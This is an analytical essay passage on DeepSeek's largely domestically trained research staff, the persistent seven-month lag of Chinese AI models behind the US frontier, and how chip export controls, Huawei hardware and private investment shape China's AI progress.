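In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent some time at an American institution, and most of them had returned to China. So DeepSeek did not depend on recruiting top Chinese researchers back from the United States, and American visa policy could not have done much to stop the company.

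Liang had also described the makers of V2 as "all local" in the interview quoted in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*. He said the team consisted of recent graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies and a few people who had graduated some years earlier. He acknowledged that the world's best 50 researchers in the field might not be in China, and hoped that his company could produce such people itself.

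This is evidence about China as a whole, because Chinese universities educate far more such people than DeepSeek could hire. But it doesn't help settle Yuan's worry about schools, because even the youngest graduates Liang was describing in 2024 had mostly finished school before Yuan raised it in September 2020. Any harm from later cuts to science lessons would appear in people who had not yet entered the job market.

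The staff study also cannot show that other companies would succeed with similar people. CSIS judged that R1 had cemented DeepSeek's reputation as China's top frontier laboratory, and a country's top laboratory is not a typical one. Pan Jiaofeng and Liu Mingxi (2025), in *世界科技发展中的中国* ("China in the world's scientific and technological development"), nevertheless use DeepSeek as their opening example of a national move from imitation to leadership, and credit it with an alternative to "piling up computing power". A single example can only illustrate a trend that other evidence has established. The later success of Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, whose open models soon ranked beside or above DeepSeek's, supports the national claim much better than anything DeepSeek did alone.

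### Li's optimism, Zheng's caution and the evidence since

Li Guojie, who called China's technology companies "rule-changers", thought DeepSeek had already begun to challenge Western dominance of AI with disruptive innovation. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, said in remarks carried by The Korea Times (2025) that DeepSeek deserved the praise, but that populism was bad for Chinese AI. He said a big gap with the United States remained in chip technology and data quality, and added, "We need to be clear what DeepSeek has not changed."

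Liang's view was closer to Zheng's. Six months before R1's release, he told 36Kr that people often said China was a year or two behind, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He said China would remain a follower until this changed.

One of the industry's customs did change, as Li said. In the days after the R1 shock, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In August 2025 it released two language models with open weights, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

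A seven-month lag is short and would have surprised most people in Washington in 2022. A lag that stays the same from year to year means that China is progressing as fast as the United States, which is an achievement, but China is catching up only if the lag shrinks. When models improve faster, a seven-month lag also means a bigger difference in what they can do.

Chips are the most likely reason the lag persists. Jianli Yang, who advocates tighter but more adaptable export controls, blames American rules and chip shortages for slowing R2, the planned successor to R1, and says Beijing made the delay worse by steering companies toward Huawei's Ascend processors. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's to run the model. Training is harder because thousands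 of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks, and a fault in one can halt the rest, whereas a much smaller group of chips can answer a user's question. A Chinese chip can therefore be useful for serving customers well before it can replace Nvidia's in a large training run.

Beijing's spending suggests that it agrees with Zheng about where the weakness is, and that it still considers chips important even though models have become more efficient. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that the government wants independence at every level of the technology but gives the most support to semiconductors, and leaves software frameworks (the programming tools developers use to build models) to the big technology companies.

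Private investors have also put money into Chinese AI and chip companies. The newsletter techbuzzchina, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, reports that Moonshot's latest funding round grew to $3.5 billion, valuing the company at $35 billion, and that shares in CXMT, China's leading maker of standard computer memory, rose by nearly 500% on their first day of trading. CXMT matters for AI because high-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of the same kind of chip, though its share price reflects what investors hope it will make. These reports support Liang's 2024 complaint, since Chinese AI companies can evidently raise plenty of money but still can't get the best chips with money alone.

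American policy has also wavered. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The 2022 and 2023 rules also covered only the sale of chips, not their remote use, so a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad. Because the controls were inconsistent and incomplete, neither their supporters nor their critics can treat China's position in 2026 as a clean test of what firm controls would have done.

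By then, some Americans no longer assumed that their country would keep its lead. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that policymakers who used to ask how to stay ahead of China must now ask how to avoid falling behind, and that the most important step is to revive the flow of talented people from abroad. The paper covers technology in general, and China already leads in some industries, so its argument is consistent with a seven-month American lead in AI models. The Hoover study gives a similar reason for concern. The United States has long relied on attracting scientists educated in other countries, but DeepSeek built its models mostly with people who had never left China.
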